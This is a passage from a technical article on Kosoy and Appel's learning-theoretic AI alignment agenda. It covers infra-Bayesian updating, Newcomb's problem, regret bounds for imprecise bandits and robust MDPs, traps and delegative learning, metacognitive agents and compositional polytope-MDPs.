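With a single probability distribution, the terms in g cancel and the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In general the terms don't cancel, but the subtraction and division affect all options equally, so the agent ranks them as it did before the observation. The rule can't be used if the denominator is zero, which happens when nothing in L could have affected the worst case.

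The drawback of this consistency is that the agent's bet depends on the reward in a case that it knows did not happen. If yellow had paid nothing, the agent would have bet on red both before and after the draw. This resembles *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the opening post of the series that launched infra-Bayesianism, presents this link as one of the theory's attractions. The post now carries a warning that the series uses obsolete notation.

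According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the update rule is equivalent to one that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had already described. Kosoy and Appel's contribution was to express it through sets of measures, or equivalently through concave functions, which made it easier to combine with learning theory.

### Newcomb's problem and Nirvana

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor presents two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take the opaque box or both. Agents that take only the opaque box leave richer, although the contents are already fixed when they choose.

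AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, presented infra-Bayesianism as a response to hypotheses that omit the true world and to environments that can simulate the agent. Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that an environment responds only to the agent's actions, but Newcomb's predictor responds to the agent's policy. An *infra-Bayesian law* gives the set or infradistribution of possible histories for each policy. The two problems are connected because Murphy can stand in for the predictor in such a law, by choosing between two ordinary environments, one for each prediction.

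That alone isn't enough, because Murphy would leave the opaque box empty whenever the agent took only that box, so the agent would take both. The setup must also ensure that predictions come true. It does this with *Nirvana*, an imaginary state of infinite reward that the agent enters whenever its action contradicts the prediction.

| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
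|---|---|---|---|
| One box, without Nirvana | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes, without Nirvana | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One box, with Nirvana | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes, with Nirvana | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Murphy avoids sending the agent to Nirvana whenever he can, so only correct predictions affect the worst case, and the agent takes one box.

Critics find this artificial because the theorist adds an infinite reward to make Murphy ignore certain cases, and could just as well have crossed those cases out. Kosoy replies that a later version doesn't need Nirvana, since it can let the probabilities vanish in the contradictory cases. This removes the infinite reward but doesn't answer the main objection, because the theorist still supplies the fact that the predictor is right. Her better reply is that classical reinforcement learners do learn to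 take one box if the original problem repeats, but fail to reach the best reward in some other repeated games of this kind, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches it across a broad class.

That class excludes a variant with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor fills the large box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor expects the agent to take both, it leaves the large box empty, so the agent never gets to prove the prediction wrong. Murphy can then choose the empty box without sending the agent to Nirvana, and the agent can guarantee only $1,000 whatever it intends to do on seeing a full box. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the agent has a chance to contradict the prediction, and the method works again.

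The noiseless variant fails a condition called *pseudocausality*, which requires, roughly, that an agent's reward not depend on what it would do in situations that never arise. Kosoy leans towards accepting the failure, because a learner has to discard a hypothesis when it sees something that hypothesis rules out. At least one critic expects more of a learning agent. Kosoy's argument is persuasive for an agent that must learn which game it is playing, but less so for one that already knows the rules.

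She also acknowledged that an existence proof is easy here, because an agent can try out whole policies and keep the best without learning anything about how the environment works. At the time, nobody had proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the general class of environments that such puzzles require.

### What counts as regret

Ordinary regret compares an agent with the best policy for the true environment. Infra-Bayesian regret compares it with the best reward that a true hypothesis allows anyone to guarantee. For a model M, let v(M) be the maximin reward per round. Then

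Regret(π, M, T) = T · v(M) − the lowest expected total reward of π in any environment consistent with M.

Suppose one of an agent's hypotheses is true and guarantees an average reward of at least 0.7 from the left button and 0.4 from the right. An agent that averages 0.7 per round has no regret on that hypothesis, even if the right button yields 0.95. It has to do better only if another of its hypotheses is also true and guarantees more. If that hypothesis guarantees 0.9 from the right button, low regret on every hypothesis requires the agent to approach 0.9.

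This weaker comparison makes learning possible. Researchers on adversarial learning usually compare the agent with the best fixed policy in hindsight, but Appel and Kosoy point to a theorem that rules this out in general, because in some families of environments with an adversary, regret in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

### The 2024 theorem on imprecise bandits

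In a *multi-armed bandit*, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, called arms, that don't affect its later options. The two buttons are an example. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcome distributions, and nature can choose a different distribution from the set every round, depending on everything that has happened so far.

In one of Kosoy's examples, a city adjusts its traffic lights every day, and the people of one neighbourhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is fixed but unknown, while the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. Classical bandit algorithms don't fit because they assume a fixed average reward for each setting of the lights. The usual adversarial methods allow the reward to change daily, but they don't fit either, because they assume it varies smoothly with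 the setting and drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light exceeds some length. Kosoy's hypotheses fix the expected total and let Murphy choose the split.

The main theorem needs four assumptions:

- Each credal set restricts only the expected value of the outcome. An outcome may include extra quantities, such as the square of the reward, so this can cover more than averages.
- The restrictions are linear equations. "The expected total is 0.6" qualifies, but "the expected total is at least 0.6" does not.
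- The reward is a convex function of the outcome and changes at a limited rate.
- A fixed number of parameters specifies each hypothesis, and they enter the equations linearly.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, starts with all the hypotheses and picks the one that guarantees the highest reward. It plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome can substantially narrow the remaining set, then removes the hypotheses that fit this average poorly and repeats. The algorithm is therefore optimistic about which hypothesis is true but pessimistic about what nature does within it. The agent loses nothing if the guaranteed reward arrives, and otherwise it learns that the hypothesis was wrong.

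Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret over N rounds is at most of the order

(R/s) · Z² · W^(5/6) · √N + Z² · C.

Z is the number of parameters, W is the number of independent equations and C is the range of the reward. R measures how unevenly the equations respond to the parameters. The number s is the sine of an angle between the set the equations describe and the boundary of the possible outcomes, and is small when the two nearly touch. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms, which may be infinite.

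Kosoy also proves a bound that grows only with the logarithm of N. It requires a positive *gap*, meaning that whenever a hypothesis would lead the agent to a bad arm, the hypothesis's predictions for that arm must differ from the truth by at least a fixed amount. For a repeated two-player game with ten moves on each side, the bound's coefficient includes a factor of 100^(17/3), or about 200 billion, before dividing by the gap.

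These bounds are not tight. Kosoy's theorem gives regret proportional to Z²√N for ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case, while earlier work had achieved Z√N. She proves that regret must depend on Z, s and R in some way, but her lower bounds grow more slowly with 1/s and R than her upper bound does. She doesn't know whether the dependence on W is necessary. The guarantee applies only to expected regret, the user must choose N in advance, and the thesis doesn't cover how long the algorithm takes to compute its choices.

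The restriction to equations is serious because many natural hypotheses are inequalities, such as "this arm pays at least 0.7". Kosoy constructs a family of hypotheses that become inequalities in a limiting case, where each confines outcomes to the part of a ball on one side of a flat cut. If the ball has D dimensions, every algorithm then has regret of at least the order of N^((D−3)/(D−1)). This bound is √N for D = 5 but N^0.9 for D = 21, where the agent learns very slowly.

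### The 2025 theorem on robust decisions

Appel and Kosoy drop the linear structure, so a model can assign any closed convex set of distributions to each action. They ask which classes of models an agent can learn at all, and build on the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary probabilities.

The coefficient measures a trade-off between keeping regret low and learning about the environment. At each round the agent has an estimate of how the environment behaves, and it picks a probability for each action. Some hypotheses make nearly the same predictions as the estimate for those actions. The data won't distinguish these hypotheses from the estimate, so the agent should choose probabilities that give it low regret under all of them. It can accept some regret under a hypothesis that makes clearly different predictions, because it will learn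 something. The coefficient is the worst-case regret under the best choice of probabilities, where ε sets how close predictions must be to count as nearly the same.

Appel and Kosoy had to change what "close" means, since distance between single distributions is symmetric but their comparison of sets is one-way. A hypothesis is compatible with the estimate if every distribution the estimate allows is near one that the hypothesis allows, even if the hypothesis also allows many others. They also replace the original algorithm's sharp cutoff between near and far hypotheses with a gradual one, because that algorithm gave no guarantee for hypotheses beyond the cutoff.

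The algorithm computes the estimate by simulating a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would eventually own more money than the whole market contains, which is impossible. The odds must therefore come to agree with every true hypothesis.

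A prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high, so the market includes an extra bettor, a pessimist. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an arm whose actual reward is 0.8, while the market keeps predicting 0.9. The pessimist profits from this overprediction, which limits how long it can last.

The regret of the combined algorithm is at most

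2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient, α is the upper limit on the total overestimate of reward, β is the upper limit on the total conflict with a true hypothesis, and δ is the probability that these limits fail. For a finite class of h hypotheses, β is at most ln(2h/δ). With δ at 1 in 1,000, that is about 14.5 for a thousand hypotheses and 21.4 for a million, so adding hypotheses requires little extra data. It can still require much more computation, since the algorithm tracks a bettor for each hypothesis.

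The upper and lower bounds on regret do not match. If the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as T^(1/2), ignoring estimation error. The bounds are still close enough to determine whether a class is learnable, meaning that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. The agent can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the agent can keep its estimation errors sublinear. No algorithm can learn the class if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

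Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to a finite version of the linear bandits in Kosoy's thesis and to the *robust Markov decision process*, in which nature picks the distribution for each transition from a set. This process has n states and k actions, and it runs for T episodes of H steps, restarting after each one. The earlier result for this setting comes from Yi Tian and colleagues' work on games between learning agents.

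| Setting | Earlier regret bound, without logarithms | Appel and Kosoy's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits | (1/s + 1) · R · Z² · √(WT) | (1/s + 1) · R · Z · √(WT) |
| Episodic robust MDPs | H² · (nk)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) | H · √(n³kT) |

In the linear case with ten parameters, the new bound is ten times smaller than the old one. Since regret grows with √T, the agent needs a hundredth as many rounds to reach a given average loss.

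The new bound for MDPs improves on the earlier one only after many episodes. The earlier bound has two factors of H, one of them because Tian and colleagues did not make Appel and Kosoy's assumption that an episode's guaranteed reward is at most 1. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds n⁷k, which is 20 million episodes for ten states and two actions.

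Appel and Kosoy say their algorithm for MDPs is not efficient. Their paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in this setting. An efficient algorithm exists for a related game, but it needs to observe the opponent's move. An agent could observe a human opponent's move but not Murphy's, because Murphy stands for things the agent doesn't know.

### Is the worst case the right case?

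Kosoy argues that a maximin agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. This is a reply to the objection that maximin seems absurd as general advice, because it would have people plan every day around having a stroke in the next few seconds. If one hypothesis caps the chance of a stroke at a low level, the agent can learn to rely on that cap.

Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the urn holds between 48 and 52 red balls, and 0.05 to the hypothesis that it could hold any number. A $100 ticket on red is worth 0.95 × $48 + 0.05 × $0 = $45.60, so the agent buys it at $45. A hypothesis under which disaster strikes whatever the agent does has no effect on its choice, because it adds the same amount to the value of every option.

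This answers the charge of paralysis but not every worry about the choice of hypotheses. The theory doesn't determine whether the range for the urn should be 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.3 to 0.7. Data can largely determine the range in a repeated problem, but not in a single decision. If the truth lies outside all of the agent's sets, the agent may do worse than the worst case it calculated.

Gilboa and Schmeidler also gave a classical argument from axioms in 1989. They proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if following maximin with some credal set. The distinctive condition is *uncertainty aversion*, which requires someone who is indifferent between two gambles to like a mixture of them at least as much as either. The cautious agent in the ticket example values a red ticket and a black ticket at $40 each, but half of each at $50, because that mixture pays $50 whatever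 happens. Anyone who sees no special merit in hedging can reject this condition, and therefore maximin.

The case for maximin is stronger in learning than in the theory of rational preference. If the agent knows only that the environment lies in some set, the maximin value is by definition the most that any policy can guarantee. One can accept this value as a minimum standard for learning without agreeing that a rational person must always prepare for the worst.

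One reader with a background in pure mathematics, who spent more than three months studying the theory, raised a different concern in early 2023. He had expected so much formalism to solve a large part of the problem and found surprisingly few results, though he thought the output impressive for what was essentially a two-person effort. The theorems of 2024 and 2025 partly address this complaint. He also doubted that real AI systems would resemble the ideal closely enough for the theory to help. He argued that although Napoleon had goals and sometimes changed his mind, a better theory of ideal agents would not have helped the British generals predict him. Kosoy guesses that understanding the ideal will still give useful insight into systems that only approximate it, but a regret bound cannot show which of them is right.

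### How much of the problem is solved?

The 2023 agenda asked for a good understanding of reinforcement learning when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. One specific goal was to extend the bandit results to full reinforcement learning, ideally covering the work of Tian and colleagues as a special case. Appel and Kosoy have extended those results to environments that have few states and reset after each episode. In that setting, and in bandits with enough structure, an agent can provably learn from hypotheses that describe only part of the world, which is progress on the question of how much data such an agent needs.

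Both papers use credal sets, the simplest kind of infradistribution. The rounds or episodes are separate, so the algorithms don't need the update rule that keeps plans consistent. Neither paper gives a regret bound for predictors like Newcomb's. A bound that grows with the number of states is also of little use in the real world, where even a crude model may have too many states to list.

The largest gap in these results is computational. The theorems show that an agent with limited computing power could manage with hypotheses simpler than the world, but the algorithms that achieve the bounds may need more computing power than the agent has.

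## Can an agent learn when some mistakes cannot be undone?

Appel and Kosoy proved their regret bounds for bandits and episodic processes, where no mistake has a lasting effect. Outside such models, an agent can fall into a trap, meaning it makes a mistake it cannot undo, such as walking off a cliff. Traps make the usual definition of learning impossible to satisfy and the more modest goal of doing well on average too computationally hard to achieve.

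### Why traps rule out a regret bound

In the two-environment example, action A pays 1 per step forever in one environment and −1 in the other, and B does the reverse. Let p be the probability that the agent takes A. Compared with the best policy, its expected loss per step is

2(1 − p) in the first environment and 2p in the second.

These losses add up to 2 whatever p is, so at least one of them is 1 or more. Over 10,000 steps, every agent therefore has an expected regret of at least 10,000 in one of the two environments. Better reasoning doesn't help, because the agent gets no evidence before it chooses and can't use the evidence it gets afterwards. So no class that contains both environments has a sublinear regret bound, and AIXI's class contains both.

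Other agents make the problem worse because, unless something can erase their memories, every interaction with them is irreversible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that if their memories can be erased, conventional learning theory fails in other ways.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways to avoid the problem. Some researchers assume that there are no traps. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or compare the agent only with the best it could still do after its earlier mistakes. By that last measure, an agent that wrecks its spacecraft in the first episode has no regret in the later ones, because nothing it does then could improve the outcome. Algorithms with such guarantees for general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, since they keep exploring at random. That is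 acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or a rescue when no simulator captures all the relevant details.

### Planning without a second try

Jessica Taylor's alternative is to maximise expected utility under a prior, but this is NP-hard when there are traps. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, it is NP-hard even with a small number of deterministic hypotheses, each with few states.

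In a made-up example of the difficulty, an agent walks down a corridor past 100 switches and must leave each one up or down. A hidden lock opens as soon as the agent puts any one of three particular switches in the right position. The agent then lives in comfort forever, but if it reaches the end with the lock still shut, it spends forever in a cell. There are 500 possible locks, all equally likely.

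An agent that knew which lock it faced would only have to set one switch correctly, but without that knowledge it has to find the pattern of ups and downs that opens the most locks. Along the way it learns only that the lock has not opened yet, so its plan amounts to one fixed pattern out of about 10^30. Finding the best pattern is a standard NP-hard problem. Setting the switches by coin flips opens 7/8 of the locks on average. Complexity theorists have proved that no fast method can guarantee a noticeably larger share, even when some pattern opens every lock, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution.

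If the agent could return to the start after a failure, the problem would be trivial. It could leave every switch up on the first trip and every switch down on the second, and one of those settings would open the lock.

### A password and the wrong kind of regret

The password game has no traps, but it violates the hoped-for regret bound of C · K^α · D^β · T^δ, where K is complexity and D is diameter. The bound had seemed reasonable because K measures how many bits the agent has to learn, and Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that in bandits, regret grows only with the square root of such a quantity. But a wrong password reveals almost nothing. Ruling out the first of the 1,048,576 possible 20-bit passwords provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit, and in the worst case the agent has to try them all, which takes about 21 million keystrokes.

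Suppose the password has n bits and the agent has just enough time to try half the possibilities, so T = n · 2^(n−1). Half the time it never finds the password, and when it does, it succeeds about halfway through on average. It therefore loses about three quarters of the reward that someone who knew the password would collect. The table compares this loss with the hoped-for limit when C, α and β are 1, δ is 1/2, K is n and D is 2n.

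| Password | Steps T | Expected regret | Hoped-for limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 5,120 | 3,840 | 14,000 |
| 20 bits | 10.5 million | 7.9 million | 2.6 million |
| 30 bits | 16 billion | 12 billion | 228 million |
| 40 bits | 22 trillion | 16.5 trillion | 15 billion |

Other constants, with δ still below 1, only change the length at which the limit fails.

Ordinary regret compares the agent with a rival that already knows the password, which the agent could find only by brute force. Kosoy therefore proposes *epistemic regret bounds*, which separate epistemic from *aleatoric* uncertainty. A learner should eventually remove the first kind and treat the second as chance. This division affects an agent's regret but not its expected utility. Over 100 million steps, the best agent's average regret is about 10.5 million if each 20-bit password counts as a separate hypothesis. If the only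 hypothesis is that the password is random, the same agent has no regret, because its rival has to guess too.

To draw the line by a rule, Kosoy borrows the idea of *sophistication* from algorithmic statistics. Consider all the ways to produce an object x by running a program p, which must halt on every input, on some data y. Keep only those whose total length is close to the shortest possible:

|p| + |y| ≤ K(x) + c.

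The sophistication of x is the length of the shortest remaining program p. The program holds the structure of x, and the data hold its random details. A million coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits but almost no sophistication, because the program only has to output its data. In the password game, the program would contain the rules and the data the password.

Kosoy hopes for a bound such as

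Regret ≤ C · P^α · 2^(η(K + c − P)) · D^β · T^δ,

where P is the environment's sophistication and η is another constant. The bound would grow moderately with the structure to be learned but exponentially with the number of random bits. If η is 1, twenty random bits multiply it by about a million, which allows for the search. Nobody has proved such a bound, and the right choice of c is also open, though Kosoy suggests the logarithm of K. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo deal with password games in a related setting by assuming that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. Random typing finds a 20-bit password about once in a million attempts, so this assumption effectively excludes the game. Kosoy considers it a starting point but not general enough.

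The same redefinition could remove the regret in the two-environment trap, as the coin inside the panel did for the heaven and hell buttons, but the agent would still end up with −1 forever half the time. Judging the agent this way is fair if nothing could have warned it, but many real dangers give some warning, and often somebody already knows about them.

### An advisor who avoids traps

In Kosoy's 2019 paper, the agent relies on an advisor's knowledge. In each round it either acts or delegates the choice to the advisor, and if it delegates, it sees both the advisor's action and the resulting state. Other researchers had studied this arrangement under the name "ask for help", but as far as Kosoy knew, nobody had proved a regret bound for it.

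The advisor need not be good at the task. Kosoy's theorem requires only that the advisor is *ε-sane*, which means that in every state

- the advisor never takes an action that lowers the best reward attainable in the long run, and
- the advisor takes a long-run optimal action with a probability greater than ε.

In a bandit with ten arms, all of them safe, an advisor who picks arms at random is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1. An agent that always delegated to this advisor would do no better than chance, so it has to learn when to act on its own.

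The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each describing the environment and how the advisor behaves in it. It then repeats the following steps.

1. It picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and adopts that hypothesis's best policy for the next T rounds.
2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis it still holds gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, it acts. Otherwise it delegates.
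3. It updates its beliefs after each round and discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If it discards the hypothesis it is following, it takes only actions that pass the check, or delegates, until the T rounds are over.

The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so an action the advisor might take under every remaining hypothesis is safe whichever of them is true. In Kosoy's two-environment example, one action gives a reward of 1 for as long as the agent keeps taking it, and the other permanently ends all reward. No action passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. The advisor's choice shows which action is safe, and the agent can then repeat it without help.

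On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's regret, averaged over the N hypotheses, is at most

C · [ηN + t/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + A)].

Here γ is the discount factor, A is the number of actions, t measures the cost of ordinary mistakes that are not fatal, and C is a fixed constant. A lower threshold η reduces the first term but increases the last two. If η shrinks like (1 − γ)^(1/4) and T grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink at the same rate. For γ close enough to 1, this gives a guarantee for each hypothesis separately:

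Regret < C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1)]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4).

If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the limit on its average loss falls to a tenth, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold. The further ahead it looks, the smaller the share of decisions for which it needs the advisor. The limit is much more sensitive to N, the number of hypotheses. Ten times as many hypotheses raise it about 32-fold, and the agent must look roughly a million times further ahead to bring it back down.

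The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer must choose the algorithm's parameters for a particular γ. One of the N hypotheses must also describe the environment and the advisor correctly, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism was built to weaken. The most demanding condition for alignment is that the advisor must be sane in every state, including states that only the agent's plans would bring about. Taylor's objection about the advisor and the nuclear reactor applies to this condition.

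Two follow-up posts address the dependence on the number of hypotheses. *Entropic Regret I* replaces that number with the entropy of the prior and a measure of the hypothesis class's dimension, but only for deterministic MDPs without traps. *Dimensional regret without resets* gives a bound that scales with dimensions of this kind rather than with the number of states and actions. It also assumes there are no traps, and extending it to delegative learning was still a goal.

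### Safe ground and approximate plans

An agent without an advisor may still know a few safe actions. In the approach called *expanding safety envelope*, it explores those first and uses what it learns to identify more. A rover that knows flat ground is safe can study a nearby slope from there, conclude that the slope is firm, drive onto it and study the next one. A theorem would compare the rover with the best policy that uses only actions the rover could have found to be safe in this way, so the rover wouldn't be penalized for not jumping a chasm it couldn't examine.

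A reader who commented on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thought that people handle traps in much this way. Humans evolved a fear of cliff edges through many individual deaths. With science, fewer people have to die, because a good theory that predicts a disaster often also predicts something harmless that people can test first. The reader acknowledged that this requires a world with strong regularities. The account plausibly describes how people avoid many dangers, and it suggests which environments a theorem should cover, but it does not help in the two-environment example, where the agent has no harmless test.

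The approach also has a technical limit. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* concedes that under a rich prior, an agent can at best discover approximately which actions are safe. If the agent sometimes takes risks, any guarantee of optimality is probably intractable. Kosoy suggests a weaker guarantee that would apply only once the agent's beliefs come close to a simpler prior, under which it can discover safe actions one after another. No one has yet proved a theorem along these lines.

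Another direction accepts that the best plan is too hard to find and asks how close an efficient agent can get. Let V(π) be a policy's expected utility under the prior, π* the best policy and π₀ some fixed baseline. The *approximation ratio* is

(V(π) − V(π₀)) / (V(π*) − V(π₀)).

If the baseline earns 40, the best policy 100 and the agent 85, the ratio is 45/60, or 0.75. For many NP-hard problems, researchers know or have conjectured the best ratio that a fast method can guarantee, and Kosoy thinks a similar result for planning is conceivable. The corridor example shows that such a result can't hold for every prior and baseline. If the baseline in the corridor is to flip coins, the limit of 7/8 means that no fast method can guarantee any fixed ratio above zero. Kosoy also asks whether the planning problem is harder than NP. She considers optimal approximation results much less likely if planning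 is as hard as every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, a class that is probably harder than NP.

### Agents that learn about computations

A *metacognitive agent* has ordinary actions and observations, plus an internal interface that lets it run any program and see the output. It starts uncertain about what programs do and learns from these runs, much as it learns about the outside world. Kosoy first called this "Turing RL", but dropped the name because "RL" (reinforcement learning) suggests an environment without traps.

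In the version Kosoy finds more interesting, the agent's beliefs about the outside world are "inside quotation". The agent has a program that defines a prior over possible worlds, such as Solomonoff's. It usually can't calculate what this prior implies, but it can treat the likelihood of an observation under the prior as the output of a program and form beliefs about that output.

Kosoy assumes that running most programs causes no irreversible harm. The agent can then experiment freely with computations even though it can't do so in the world. She argues that if it survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate Bayes-optimal behaviour in the world.

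Before touching a switch in the corridor, an agent of this kind can quickly compute the chance that any given sequence of settings would open the lock, and it can look for patterns in the results. Suppose each of the 500 locks opens if some odd-numbered switch is up or some even-numbered switch is down. An agent that notices this can leave all the odd switches up and all the even ones down, and the lock will certainly open. If the list of locks has no such pattern, the problem remains NP-hard, and practice does not change that. An efficient agent can therefore approximate the best plan only when the relevant computations have regularities that it can learn.

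Metacognition also doesn't help with the two-environment trap, where even a perfect planner with a 50–50 prior picks the wrong action half the time. The condition that the agent survives long enough is important because the agent may meet a trap before learning the facts that would have revealed it.

The agent's hypotheses about computations can't all be complete, since no computable hypothesis gives the output of every program. This is one reason to combine metacognition with infra-Bayesianism. But the outside world becomes easier to describe, because "the world follows program P" is a simple hypothesis even if the agent can't yet work out what P predicts. Kosoy also thinks such an agent could arguably use what it learns about computations to improve its own learning algorithm. More speculatively, she suggests the model may describe conscious human reasoning, which would make it relevant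 to Physicalist Superimitation.

Researchers at MIRI had already studied *logical uncertainty*, uncertainty about facts that one could in principle work out. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed *logical induction*, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it receives proved theorems. Kosoy thinks that logical induction may have a place in her framework but that it does not do what she needs.

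| | Logical induction | Kosoy's aim for metacognitive agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the guarantee covers | Quality of beliefs | Success in the outside world |
| Speed of learning | No useful rate | A practical rate |
| Source of evidence | A fixed sequence of theorems | Programs the agent chooses to run |
| Computing cost | Not considered | Low enough to be feasible |
| Improves its own learning | No | Yes |

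The comparison is uneven, because Garrabrant and colleagues proved their guarantees, while the right-hand column is a list of requirements.

Kosoy proposes starting from the theory of *finite automata*, simple machines that read symbols one at a time and have a limited number of internal states. A learner can identify an unknown automaton efficiently if it can run the automaton on any input and get a counterexample whenever it proposes a wrong description. The number of queries it needs grows only as a power of the number of states. A metacognitive agent can run programs, but nobody gives it counterexamples. Kosoy suggests that it might find one when a plan earns less than the agent expected from its beliefs about computations. She also wants the number of queries to depend on the length of the automaton's description rather than on its number of states. For example, a machine that checks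 whether the number of 1s in a string is a multiple of one million needs a million states, even though it can be described in one line.

In her funding proposal for CORAL, Kosoy says that the theory of metacognitive agents can explain how agents handle traps. But as of 2026, she and Appel appear to have published no regret bound for a metacognitive agent in a world with traps. The explanation remains informal, and the agenda's main proved result about traps is still the one on delegative learning.

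## Is there an agent that could be computed efficiently?

Traps make good planning NP-hard, but an agent can also run out of computing power in a world without traps. How much it needs depends largely on its prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets four conditions for a frugal universal prior:

- It gives more probability to hypotheses that are simpler to describe.
- It includes models sophisticated enough to apply to the real world.
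- For each hypothesis, an agent can feasibly find a nearly optimal policy, for example in a time that grows only as a power of the length of the history and of the hypothesis's description.
- If there are no traps, some feasible learning algorithm has a good regret bound.

Known priors meet some of these conditions and fail others.

| Prior over | Favours simplicity | Rich enough | Feasible planning | Feasible learning |
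|---|---|---|---|---|
| All programs (Solomonoff) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Programs with a time limit | Yes | Yes, if the limit is generous | Usually not | Usually not |
| MDPs with few states | Usually not | No | Yes, without traps | Yes, without traps |
| MDPs with linear features | Usually not | No | Yes, without traps | Yes, without traps |

In an MDP with linear features, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, so the agent can learn the weights instead of studying every state separately.

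Kosoy thinks feasible learning is probably a stricter condition than feasible planning. For example, suppose a fast cipher generates a stream of bits from a 128-bit key, and an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If the agent knew the key, it could compute every bit quickly. A few hundred bits of the stream are almost certainly enough to determine the key, but to find it the agent has to break the cipher, and there are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys to try. Any language that can express a secure cipher therefore contains short, fast hypotheses that no feasible agent can learn. The bound that Kosoy hopes to prove for password games would tolerate this failure, because the key consists of random bits.

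### Why the language matters

A general algorithm for MDPs treats every state separately, so its running time and the data it needs both grow with the number of states. An environment of ten objects with ten possible states each has 10^10 joint states. With that many states, Appel and Kosoy's bound for episodic processes, which ignores computational limits, would become informative only after more than 10^30 episodes.

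Most real environments have structure that makes them easier to describe. If the ten objects change independently, ten tables of 100 transition probabilities describe them, whereas a single table of their joint states would have 10^20 entries. But planning can be hard even when the description is short. For example, nobody can compute perfect play in chess, although its rules fit on a few pages.

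Kosoy therefore wants a *compositional language*, in which one builds large models from small ones through operations that keep planning and learning feasible. Ordinary programming languages are also compositional, but their programs can use unlimited resources or never halt. She suggests that imposing time limits may work badly because the limits are unrelated to how the programs fit together. She has three candidates for a better language, and the final answer may combine several.

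### Compositional polytope-MDPs

Kosoy's language of *compositional polytope-MDPs* relies on two features of ordinary life. People can often plan separate activities more or less independently, and they can make long-term plans without working out every short-term detail. Someone booking a trip to Paris has to think about flights and hotels, but not yet about how to walk down the airport escalator.

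The building blocks are small MDPs in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Let q(s, a) be the fraction of time that the agent spends, in the long run, in state s taking action a. The possible values of q satisfy

q(s, a) ≥ 0, Σ q(s, a) = 1, and

Σ_a q(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} q(s, a) · P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,

where P gives the transition probabilities. The equation for s′ means that the agent enters each state as often as it leaves. Since all these conditions are linear, the solutions form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The average reward is also linear in q, so the agent can find the best policy by linear programming, for which efficient methods exist.

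One of the language's operations puts two environments side by side, where they do not interact and only one is active at a time. The combined environment has at least as many states as the product of the two state counts, but its reward is a weighted sum of the two rewards, so the agent can plan for each environment separately. With ten environments of ten states each, the agent solves ten small problems instead of one with at least ten billion states.

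The other operation places fast environments inside a slow one. For example, a farmer's field changes from season to season, while the farmer's tasks change from hour to hour. The fraction of time spent weeding acts as a single "action" in the seasonal environment, where it affects the chance of a good harvest. The farmer first works out the best daily routine for each amount of weeding, then chooses the amount that gives the best combination of daily comfort and future harvests. Weeding has no reward of its own, but the seasonal plan gives it a value. Kosoy sees this as a natural way to formalize *instrumental values*, the value things have as means to something else.

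A short description in this language can define an environment with exponentially many states, but under certain assumptions about the reward, the agent can still find the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. In the farming example, the best attainable daily reward must be a linear function of the amount of weeding, up to a constant. The slow environment must also change rarely enough for the fast behaviour to settle into stable proportions. Kosoy's published argument is only a proof sketch.

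The language has no regret bound yet, even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. Kosoy also wants to add more operations, an infra-Bayesian version and an account of how the agent's observations represent the underlying states. Environments that the language joins side by side must be independent, which is a strong restriction because they cannot share a limited resource. One of her examples is a person who plans next month's exercise and research separately, but in practice the two compete for the same hours.

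### String machines

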